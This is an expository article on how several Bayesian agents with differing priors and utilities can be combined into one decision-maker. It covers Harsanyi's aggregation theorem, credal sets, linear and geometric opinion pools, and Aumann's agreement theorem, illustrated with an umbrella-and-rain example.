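# When Bayesians Disagree: Aggregating Different Priors into One Agent, and Whether the Result Is Imprecise

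## Bayesian agents, unanimity and Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker with one probability distribution, which expresses its beliefs, and one utility function, which expresses its tastes. It prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. Often several such agents have to act as one. Committee members may expect different results from the policy they must vote on, a government answers to citizens who disagree about both facts and goals, and engineers may combine several models into one AI system or have one system serve several people. Since the 1950s, economists and statisticians have asked what kind of decision-maker such a group can be. If its members differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group that follows every preference they all share usually cannot be a Bayesian agent. One alternative is an agent with imprecise beliefs, which has a set of probability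 distributions instead of a single one.

### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is one way the world could turn out, an outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act gives an outcome for each state. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, introduce the subject with someone who can take an umbrella to work or travel light. With some invented utilities the choice looks like this:

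| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | dry, hands full: 6 | dry, hands full: 6 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state: EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)). For a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.3, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 and carrying it has an expected utility of 6, so the walker leaves it. The walker would carry it if they gave rain a probability above 0.4.

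The 6 means that the walker is indifferent between a dry walk with full hands and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the preferences unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the theory back to four axioms. Completeness, the axiom that groups find hardest to satisfy, requires the agent to rank any two options, possibly as tied. Transitivity prevents those rankings from forming a cycle. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them decides the comparison.

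The walker's 0.3 comes from a prior, the probability distribution an agent starts with before conditioning on evidence. Conditioning, the Bayesian rule for learning, changes the agent's probability for *X* to *p*(*X* and *E*) / *p*(*E*) after it learns *E*. Suppose dark clouds appear on 80 percent of mornings before rain and on 20 percent of the others. The probability of clouds and rain is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of clouds without rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A walker who sees clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Leaving the umbrella is now worth only 3.7, so the walker carries it.

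Economists speak of risk when the situation supplies the probabilities, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when it does not, as in a bet on a horse race. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, match each case with its classic theory. For risk, this is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of 1944, in which the options are lotteries and the description of each lottery includes its probabilities. For uncertainty, it is Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, in which the options are acts with no probabilities attached. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with exactly one probability distribution. Those probabilities belong to the agent, and two people who both satisfy the axioms can have different ones.

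### The Pareto condition

At a minimum, one might expect a group to follow its members' preferences when they all agree. The weak Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires the group to prefer one option to another if every member does, according to that member's own beliefs and utilities. The strong condition also requires the group to prefer the option if some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. A companion principle, Pareto indifference, requires the group to be indifferent between two options if every member is.

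The condition does not determine how to resolve disagreements, so a group can satisfy it and still favour Ann over Bob whenever the two disagree. It also applies regardless of people's reasons. Two colleagues who both want to bring the umbrella count as agreeing even if one thinks rain is likely and the other just doesn't mind carrying it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Weak as it looks, the economist John Harsanyi showed that unanimity nearly dictates the form of a group's preferences when everyone works with the same probabilities. The result goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each individual has expected-utility preferences over lotteries, that the group does too, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a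 constant:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*

With Pareto indifference alone, the weights can have any sign, so a group could in principle count a member's satisfaction against an option. Stronger unanimity conditions exclude this. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers many profiles of utility functions at once. In this version, the weights cannot be negative if the group finds one option at least as good as another whenever every member does, and they are all positive under the strong Pareto condition.

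Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Say that Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. How good is it, for the pair, if Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry? Toss a fair coin and consider two gambles on it:

- **Together:** on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
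- **Apart:** on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both gambles. Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Neither cares which gamble they face, so by Pareto indifference the group does not care either. The group maximises expected utility as well, so the two gambles must have the same expected utility on the group's scale. Set coconuts for both at zero, cancel the halves, and what remains is

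*W*(apple, strawberry) = *W*(apple, coconut) + *W*(coconut, strawberry).

The value of the joint outcome is now the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. Ann's part is *W*(apple, coconut). When Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann has anything at stake, so the group must rank the options as she does. Her part is therefore her utility of 0.6 times a weight, which is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Bob's part works the same way. If both weights are one half, the joint outcome is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. In *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, Border (1985) gave a short geometric proof and noted that Harsanyi's own proof had relied on assumptions the result does not need.

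The theorem leaves the weights open. They depend on the scale one picks for each person's utilities, so "equal weights" means little until someone has said how Ann's units compare with Bob's. The economist Amartya Sen raised this against Harsanyi, who had presented the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and Sen added that a number which represents choices among lotteries need not measure anyone's welfare. Both objections matter a great deal for ethics. They matter much less if the aim is only to describe what a group agent's preferences look like, since the weighted sum does that whatever the utilities measure. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people: on Harsanyi's assumptions, it would maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for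 what such an AI should aim at.)

The proof assumes shared probabilities, since Ann, Bob and the group all give the coin a probability of one half of landing heads. If rain replaces heads, and Ann gives rain a probability of 0.3 and Bob 0.9, Ann is still indifferent, because she gets her apple exactly when it rains in either gamble. But Bob strongly prefers the gamble that awards the prizes together, because he expects to get his strawberry with probability 0.9 in that gamble and 0.1 in the other. The proof can then no longer start from the indifference of both. Harsanyi did not face this difficulty because the probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are the same for everybody.

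Mongin and Pivato locate the same assumption in the algebra. Take a weighted sum of two Bayesian agents' expected utilities. If state *s* occurs and brings outcome *x*, it contributes

*a* · *p*A(*s*) · *u*A(*x*) + *b* · *p*B(*s*) · *u*B(*x*).

For the group to be a Bayesian agent too, this has to reduce (constants aside) to one probability times one utility. If the two probabilities are equal, they factor out and leave Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. Equal utilities also factor out, leaving a weighted average of the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. With equal weights, Ann's 0.3 and Bob's 0.9 give a group probability of 0.6.

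### Credal sets and incomplete preferences

People with the same tastes can keep all their probabilities instead of averaging them. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that represents imprecise beliefs, whereas a single distribution represents sharp beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee inside one head, with each distribution as one member's opinion.

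Much of the original motivation for credal sets came from individual agents rather than groups. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both give heads a probability of 0.5 if they must name a number, although their evidence is very different. With credal sets, the first person's set contains only 0.5, while the second person's can contain every value from 0 to 1. An agent with a credal set learns from evidence by conditioning every distribution in the set on that evidence.

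Such an agent also needs a way of comparing acts, and the usual one comes from the economist Truman Bewley. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) defines Bewley preferences by a utility function *u* and a credal set *P*: act *f* is at least as good as act *g* exactly when every distribution in *P* gives *f* at least as high an expected utility as *g*. If *f* has the higher expected utility under some distributions and *g* has it under others, the agent does not rank them. Bewley preferences have every property of ordinary expected-utility preferences except completeness.

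Preferences that leave some pairs unranked in this way are incomplete. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the walker is indifferent, adding a penny to one option makes it the preferred one, but if the walker can't rank them, they will often remain unranked after the penny is added.

Models of incomplete preferences go back to the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1962. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) argues that leaving options unranked can be more rational than pretending to know which is better. One objection is that someone eventually has to act. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore needs a default for the pairs it cannot rank, much as a criminal court acquits when the prosecution has not proved guilt.

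### Two people and one umbrella

Ann and Bob walk to work together with one umbrella between them. They share the utilities in the umbrella table, but Ann gives rain a probability of 0.3 and Bob gives it 0.9. They depart from their default only when both agree. The utility of carrying the umbrella is *c*, which can vary with the umbrella's weight. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 7 by Ann's probabilities and 1 by Bob's. Both therefore prefer to carry it if *c* is above 7 and to leave it if *c* is below 1. If *c* is between 1 and 7, they disagree and the pair has no preference.

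Suppose one person has the same utilities and the credal set [0.3, 0.9]. Leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), which falls from 7 to 1 as *p* goes from 0.3 to 0.9. Under Bewley's rule this person, like the pair, prefers carrying when *c* is above 7, prefers leaving when *c* is below 1, and has no ranking in between.

The match holds for any two acts. The expected advantage of *f* over *g* is *p* times its advantage in rain plus (1 − *p*) times its advantage in dry weather, which is a straight line in *p*. If the line is above zero at 0.3 and at 0.9, it is above zero everywhere between them. So if Ann and Bob both prefer *f*, then *f* has the higher expected value at every probability in the interval. The converse holds because the interval includes their own two probabilities. With more states or more members, the interval becomes a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of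 the members' distributions, and the same argument applies. Because adding these averages doesn't change the unanimous preferences, Danan and colleagues require the credal set to be convex (and closed) so that the preferences determine it uniquely.

No sharp prior gives these preferences. A Bayesian agent would be indifferent at only one value of *c* and have a strict preference at every other, whereas the pair has no preference at 6 or at 6.1. If the default is to leave the umbrella at home, the pair takes it only when *c* is above 7, and an observer might conclude that Ann decides. If the default is to bring it, the pair leaves it only when *c* is below 1, as Bob would. An observer has to see both defaults to tell that the pair has no single probability for rain.

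Evidence can end the deadlock. If dark clouds appear, and Ann and Bob agree on how well clouds predict rain, Ann's probability of rain rises to about 0.63 and Bob's to about 0.97. The person with the credal set now has the interval between those values. At *c* = 6, all of them now want the umbrella.

The Pareto condition doesn't require Ann and Bob to keep the whole interval. Danan and colleagues proved that if a group with Bewley preferences follows its members' unanimous preferences wherever the members value the possible outcomes alike, its credal set must lie inside the convex hull of the members' credal sets. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) revisits this result. The group's set can be smaller than the hull, even a single distribution, so the average of 0.6 is as acceptable as [0.3, 0.9]. Ann and Bob end up with the full interval because they act only on their agreement.

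Groups that share their probabilities or their tastes can therefore remain Bayesian, but most groups share neither. If Ann thinks rain unlikely and hates getting wet, while Bob expects rain and hates carrying things, neither a probability nor a utility factors out of the weighted sum. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, ask whether Harsanyi's theorem has a counterpart when all the probabilities are subjective. For Ann and Bob, the question is what sort of agent they can form together if it must respect every preference they share.

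## Averaging probabilities into one distribution, 1961 to 1986

Statisticians began with the simpler half of Ann and Bob's problem, leaving tastes aside and asking how to combine several probability distributions into one. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered a decision-maker who knows little about some quantity, asks several experts for their distributions, and must combine them before starting a Bayesian analysis. A committee that must act on a single set of probabilities faces the same problem. A rule for combining distributions is called a pooling function, and most of the work concerned two families of these functions.

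### Linear and geometric pools

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. The weights *w* are non-negative and add up to 1, and the group's probability for an event *A* is

*P*(*A*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*A*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*A*).

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies where the linear pool adds. For each state *s*, it raises every member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results:

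*P*(*s*) = *c* · *P*₁(*s*)^*w*₁ · … · *P*ₙ(*s*)^*w*ₙ.

The constant *c* rescales the products so that they add up to 1 over all the states. The probability of a larger event is the sum over its states. (Averaging the log-probabilities of several neural networks and rescaling gives the same formula.)

With equal weights, the linear pool of Ann's 0.3 and Bob's 0.9 is 0.60, as before. The geometric pool first assigns √(0.3 × 0.9), about 0.520, to rain and √(0.7 × 0.1), about 0.265, to dry weather. Dividing 0.520 by the sum of the two gives a probability of rain of about 0.66. The result is closer to Bob's because, with two states, the geometric pool averages the logarithms of the odds, and Bob's odds of 9 to 1 are further from even than Ann's 3 to 7.

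Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, characterise each pool as the distribution closest to the members' own under a particular measure of distance. With equal weights, the linear pool minimises the total squared difference between the group's probabilities and the members'. The geometric pool minimises the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for member *i* is the sum over states of *P*(*s*) · log(*P*(*s*)/*P*ᵢ(*s*)). This divergence becomes very large if the group gives substantial probability to a state that a member thinks almost impossible. So if one member gives a state zero probability, the geometric pool must too, whereas an equal linear pool of 0 and 0.9 is 0.45. If every state has a member who rules it out, the geometric pool does not exist, so Dietrich and List define it only for members who give every state positive probability.

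### Marginalisation and the linear pool

Weather forecasters may give separate probabilities for heavy rain and light rain, while the walkers only care whether it rains. Marginalising a distribution means dropping such a distinction by adding the probabilities together. A natural requirement is that the group gets the same answer whether its members marginalise before or after pooling.

The geometric pool does not meet this requirement. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and dry weather 1/2. Stefan swaps the first two numbers and agrees on the third. If they pool over rain and no rain, the geometric pool for dry weather is 0.5. If they pool over all three states, it is about 0.515, even though both give dry weather 0.5. The geometric averages for heavy and light rain add up to less than 0.5 because Rodrigo and Stefan disagree about how likely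 each is, and rescaling the averages to sum to 1 gives part of the missing probability to dry weather.

McConway (1981), in *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools*, proved that with three or more states, a pooling function that commutes with marginalisation must be linear. János Aczél and Carl Wagner had also reached this theorem in 1980. Dietrich and List state it with two axioms: the group adopts any distribution on which all its members agree, and the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. McConway showed that the second axiom, event-by-event pooling, is equivalent to the marginalisation requirement.

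For the main step of the proof, let *G* be the function that turns the members' probabilities for an event into the group's. Heavy rain and light rain exclude each other, so each member's probability for rain is the sum of their probabilities for the two, and so is the group's. Hence *G*(*a* + *b*) = *G*(*a*) + *G*(*b*) for any such lists *a* and *b* of the members' probabilities, and the only functions of this kind that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. Unanimity makes the weights add up to 1. With only two states, rain can't be divided into heavy and light, so the argument fails, which is why nothing seems wrong with the geometric pool for Ann and Bob.

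For a group with shared tastes, the choice of pooling function also affects whether the group satisfies the Pareto condition. Suppose Rodrigo and Stefan can have either a ticket worth 1 if the day is dry or a sure 0.51. Both value the ticket at 0.5, so both prefer the sure payment. A group that uses the three-state geometric pool values the ticket at 0.515, so it takes the ticket against both men's preferences. Elkin and Pettigrew derive from a theorem of Mongin's that every pooling function except the linear ones allows a case like this.

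Event-by-event pooling also has drawbacks. Dietrich and List observe that it seems odd that the group's probability for "snow or wind" must ignore what the members think about snow and about wind. The theorem also prevents a group from trusting different people on different questions. If Rodrigo alone decided the probability of heavy rain and Stefan alone that of light rain, heavy and light rain would each get 1/6. With 1/2 for dry weather, the total would be 5/6 rather than 1.

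### External Bayesianity and the geometric pool

Suppose the barometer falls on 60 percent of mornings before rain and on 30 percent of the others, and Ann and Bob both know this. A fall doubles anyone's odds of rain. It raises Ann's probability from 0.3 to about 0.46 and Bob's from 0.9 to about 0.95. The pair can pool their opinions first and then update the result, or they can each update first and pool afterwards:

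| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.75 | about 0.70 |
| Geometric pool | about 0.80 | about 0.80 |

The difference can change their decision. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 2.5 if the probability of rain is 0.75 and almost 3 if it is 0.70. If carrying it is worth 2.7, a pair using a linear pool takes the umbrella when they pool before reading the barometer and leaves it when they read the barometer first. Dietrich and List warn that anyone who controls when the news arrives could exploit this.

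In a 1964 report for the RAND Corporation, Albert Madansky called a group externally Bayesian if it gets the same result whether its members update before or after their probabilities are pooled. *Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) shows in two lines of algebra why the geometric pool has this property. Updating multiplies every member's probability for a state by the same likelihood. The pool raises each copy of that likelihood to the power of a member's weight, and since the weights add up to 1, the copies multiply back to one likelihood. Linear pools lack this property except in special cases. For two people, Madansky proved that the results match only if one person has all the weight, both gave the evidence the same probability, or both give rain the same probability after the evidence.

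*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the geometric pool is the only externally Bayesian pooling function. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described all the externally Bayesian functions and showed that singling out the geometric ones requires extra assumptions. Dietrich and List consider those assumptions technical and not compelling in themselves. The axiomatic case for the geometric pool is therefore weaker than the one for the linear pool.

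The two sets of axioms can both hold only if the pool copies one member's distribution. A pooling function that works event by event and preserves unanimity is linear, and a linear pool that gives weight to more than one member is not externally Bayesian for all opinions. In another paper from the same period, Genest found that two intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality led to a consensus that ignored all opinions but one.

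It is less clear that a group should be externally Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. The newspaper reports that it did, as Daniel had expected. Daniel now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight, but on their reading external Bayesianity leaves the weights unchanged. Howard Raiffa worked out in 1968 how the weights of a linear pool must change for the group to update by conditioning. Each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability the member had assigned to the evidence.

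Ann had given a falling barometer a probability of 0.39 and Bob had given it 0.57, so their weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.41 and 0.59. With these weights, the linear pool of their updated opinions is 0.75, the same as when they pool before updating. The pair behaves like a Bayesian who thinks that either Ann or Bob has the right probabilities and who gradually learns which. So a group with shared tastes can remain Bayesian as evidence comes in if it pools once, at the start, and then lets the weights change.

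This way of learning can also create correlations that no member believes in. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Bill, who gives heads on a biased coin 0.25 and rain 0.7, and Sue, who gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Their equal linear pool gives heads 0.425, rain 0.55 and the two together 0.2075, which is less than 0.234, the product of the pooled probabilities. Heads counts in favour of Sue's opinions, and she expects less rain than Bill does, so for the group heads becomes a sign of dry weather. Elkin and Pettigrew construct a set of bets on which Bill and Sue are certain to lose money. But they lose because they take some prices from the pool and calculate others by multiplying, as though the coin and the weather were still independent. If they took every price from the pool, no set of bets could guarantee a loss. The geometric pool keeps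 the coin and the weather independent here, though Dietrich and List note that it does not always preserve independence.

### DeGroot's repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which committee members come to agree, instead of keeping their own opinions while the committee acts on a pooled distribution. Each member assigns weights to everyone in the group, including themselves, and replaces their opinion with the linear pool that these weights produce. They then repeat this with the same weights and the new opinions.

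Suppose Ann gives herself a weight of 0.8 and Bob 0.2, while Bob gives himself 0.6 and Ann 0.4. After one round, Ann's probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.42 and Bob's falls from 0.9 to 0.66. After two rounds they are at about 0.47 and 0.56, and they converge on 0.5. This is a linear pool in which Ann has a weight of 2/3 and Bob 1/3. In general, if *T* is the table of weights with one row per member, the final weights are the list *v* that satisfies *vT* = *v* and adds up to 1. A member's influence thus depends on how much weight others give them and how much weight those others get.

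The process does not always lead to agreement. If Ann and Bob each gave all the weight to the other, they would swap opinions forever, and two factions that give each other no weight can go on disagreeing. The model also assumes that people keep the same weights in every round, even though a colleague who has already taken everyone's views into account is no longer an independent source.

No one learns anything about the weather either. Ann and Bob agree at 0.5 only because they are willing to defer to each other. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, study repeated pooling of this kind as a way of narrowing a range of opinions without evidence. They prove that conditioning on an experiment with finitely many possible results is never guaranteed to narrow the range.

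### Where the weights come from

In DeGroot's method, members supply their own weights, but in the other methods someone has to choose them. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, reviewed the meanings that statisticians had proposed for these weights. For example, a weight might measure a member's competence, or all the weights might be equal so that every member counts the same.

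An equally weighted average of several guesses always has a lower squared error than the guesses have on average, unless they are all the same. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three people guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, when it weighs 91. The average guess has a squared error of about 22, while the three guesses have an average squared error of about 31. The average can still be worse than the best guess, and here it is worse than two of the three. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, surveyed more than 200 publications and found that simple combinations often do about as well as complicated ones.

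For the geometric pool, de Carvalho and colleagues discuss choosing the weights that make the pooled distribution as spread out as possible. Ann and Bob would then get weights of about 0.72 and 0.28, because these make the pooled probability exactly 0.5, regardless of which of them knew more about the weather. De Carvalho and colleagues prefer to put a prior on the weights and learn them from data. This worked in several of their applications, but some combinations of opinions and data left the weights undetermined.

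One can also treat the experts' opinions as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to them. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found conditions under which this yields a linear pool. The decision-maker has to specify only what they expect the experts to say on average, and the updating formula must satisfy a consistency condition. The approach suits an outsider who consults experts, but it is harder to apply to a committee because it requires a prior about how reliable each member is, and Ann and Bob may disagree about that too.

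### Why no rule won

Even with agreed weights, the right way to pool opinions depends on whether the members formed them from the same evidence. Suppose two climate experts both give an event a probability of 0.9. If they have studied the same data, 0.9 is a sensible answer for the pair. But if both started at 0.5 and each then found independent evidence, their combined evidence gives odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of almost 0.99. Linear and geometric pools return 0.9 in either case, and a group's case can't be identified from the reported probabilities alone. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when the information is shared and a multiplicative rule when it is private, with a correction for the prior the members started from. DeGroot and Mortera (1991), in *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, derived the best pool for members who share a prior and have seen different data.

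By 1986 the literature was large enough for a critical survey, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), which included a taxonomy of the proposed solutions, an annotated bibliography and a list of research directions. Theorems had by then characterised both main pools, and statisticians knew that the axioms behind them conflict. Almost forty years later, Elkin and Pettigrew still conclude that no pooling strategy does everything and that a group should choose one for its purpose. They connect the linear pool with decisions under shared utilities and with accuracy, because if a group adopts any distribution that is not a linear pool of its members' opinions, there is another that every member expects to be more accurate. They think multiplicative pooling better preserves the evidence behind the members' opinions. Most of this research assumed that a group of Bayesians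 must end up with a single distribution. Stewart and Ojea Quintana (2018), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, reject that assumption and favour keeping a whole set of distributions.

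## The common prior assumption, 1976 to 2006

Pooling rules are for people who still disagree after hearing each other out. Many economists and game theorists assume that rational people never do. On that view, people with the same evidence should have the same probabilities, so Ann's 0.3 and Bob's 0.9 show only that one of them has seen something the other has not. If they shared all their evidence, they would have the same probability for rain. Their tastes would then combine into one utility function by Harsanyi's theorem, and the pair would be an ordinary Bayesian agent.

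The idea comes from Harsanyi's work on games in which the players lack information about one another. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (1967), Harsanyi called the players' beliefs consistent if each player's beliefs come from conditioning the same basic distribution on that player's own information. Economists now call this distribution a common prior. In the third part, Harsanyi showed that when such a distribution exists, it is essentially unique.

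### Aumann's agreement theorem

An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

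Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also illustrates. Suppose a fair four-sided die has landed on 1. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Ann's probability that the number is 1 or 4 is 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3. Bob knows Ann's probability because it would be 1/2 whether the number was low or high. Ann knows Bob's because she knows the number isn't 4. But Bob can't rule out a 3. If the die showed 3, Ann would know only that the number was high, and she could not tell whether Bob's probability was 1/3 or 1. So Bob does not know that Ann knows his probability, and their probabilities can differ.

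Ann and Bob now announce their answers in turn. Ann says 1/2, as Bob expected, and Bob says 1/3, as Ann expected. If the die had shown 3, Bob's answer would have ruled out 4 for Ann, and she would now say 0. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Bob can rule out 3, and his answer becomes 1/2. Announcing the first two answers started them towards agreement, even though both already knew what those answers would be.

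The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* gives a short proof of the theorem. Let *M* be the narrowest event that is common knowledge. If Ann's probability for an event *A* is commonly known to be *q*₁, then it must be *q*₁ for every piece of private information she could have within *M*. Those pieces together make up *M*, so the prior probability of *A* given *M* is an average of numbers that all equal *q*₁, and so equals *q*₁. The same argument for Bob gives *q*₂. Since both are the probability of *A* given *M* under a single prior, *q*₁ = *q*₂. If Ann and Bob had different priors, the two averages would come from different distributions and could differ.

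The averaging argument also works when only a range is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is between 0.5 and 0.6 and that Bob's is between 0.55 and 0.7, the probability given *M* lies in both ranges, so their probabilities can't differ by more than the combined widths of the ranges. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a more general bound that holds even when the common knowledge is only approximate.

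### How much talk agreement takes

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, examined how long such conversations have to be. One of Aaronson's small examples fits the umbrella story. Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior on which the barometer is equally likely to be falling or steady, the sky is equally likely to be cloudy or clear, and the two are independent. The chance of rain given both readings is:

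| | Cloudy | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling | 1 | 2/3 |
| Barometer steady | 1/3 | 0 |

Ann has read the barometer, which is falling, and Bob has seen a clear sky. Ann's probability of rain is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 5/6, and Bob's is the average of 2/3 and 0, or 1/3. Ann announces 5/6. She would have announced 1/6 if the barometer were steady, so Bob works out that it is falling and raises his probability to 2/3. He announces 2/3. He would have announced 1 if he had seen clouds, so Ann works out that the sky is clear and lowers her probability to 2/3.

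Pooling the first opinions would have given a different result, as with the two climate experts who had independent evidence. The equal linear pool of 5/6 and 1/3 is about 0.58. Bayesians with a common prior treat each other's opinions as evidence, whereas the members of DeGroot's committee only average them.

In the example, Ann can't tell before Bob's first reply whether he will say 1 or 2/3, and the average of the two is 5/6, her own estimate. Aaronson, following a result of the economist Robin Hanson, shows that this holds in general. If Bob says that useful quantum computers have a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice answers 90 percent, she should expect his next estimate to average 90 percent, which few people expect when they enter an argument.

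John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis had observed that with finitely many states, people who take turns announcing their estimates eventually agree. Aaronson showed that two people need at most 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4, for example, they need at most 64 messages, however much each of them knows. The proof uses the average square of the current estimate over all the states. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. The limit is of the same order even if each message is only two bits.

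Doing the calculations is harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal Bayesians closely enough to fool an observer, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the same tolerances, that expression equals about 262,000. Aaronson called the procedure impractical but expected that others could improve it.

People can also agree without combining what they know. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private and consider whether the two coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although their two results together would settle the question. A committee that wants its members' evidence as well as their agreement may therefore have to ask for more than their probabilities. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson's work left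 open the question of when an agreed estimate is roughly correct.

### The dispute over common priors

All these results depend on the common prior. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann made the assumption explicit and used it to derive correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which the players act on possibly related private signals and none would gain by acting otherwise. Under this assumption, people can have different probabilities, but only because they have different information. Aumann was willing to count upbringing and even genetic makeup as information.

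Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal utilities but not truly personal probabilities, although Savage's theory derives both from one person's preferences. He thought that perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors came from Aumann's theorem, which implies that people with a common prior could never openly agree to disagree. Yet apparently rational people seem to do so all the time.

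Some of those disagreements may have another cause. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), pointed out that besides a common prior, the proof needs it to be common knowledge which prior that is, that everyone updates by conditioning, that people who know something know that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. In Lederman's examples, one of these assumptions is weakened, and people with the same prior still disagree even though their probabilities are common knowledge. So two scientists who have argued for decades might share a prior without its being common knowledge that they do. The examples weaken the inference from public disagreement to different priors, but they give no reason to think that priors are the same. Lederman also noted that the original theorem extends to imprecise beliefs. If two people start from the same credal set, and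 the sets of probabilities they now give an event are common knowledge, those sets must be identical.

In his 1998 paper *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, the economist Faruk Gul raised the more basic objection that the assumption's meaning was unclear. A model of what Ann believes, what she believes about Bob's beliefs, and so on, contains many states besides the real one. On one reading, these states are only notation for people's current beliefs. Ann and Bob were then never at an earlier stage where they knew nothing and held a prior, so it makes no sense to ask whether they had the same one. On the other reading, the earlier stage is real, but Gul considered this reading distinctly un-Bayesian and saw problems in it with both the common prior and the idea of having beliefs about one's own actions.

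Aumann replied in the same year that differences in probabilities should reflect "differences in information only", as quoted by Lederman. Hanson later summarised the argument as the claim that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. That claim does not follow from Savage's axioms. The reply is therefore most persuasive to someone who already thinks that a body of evidence supports exactly one probability, which defenders of personal probability deny.

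### Common priors and bets

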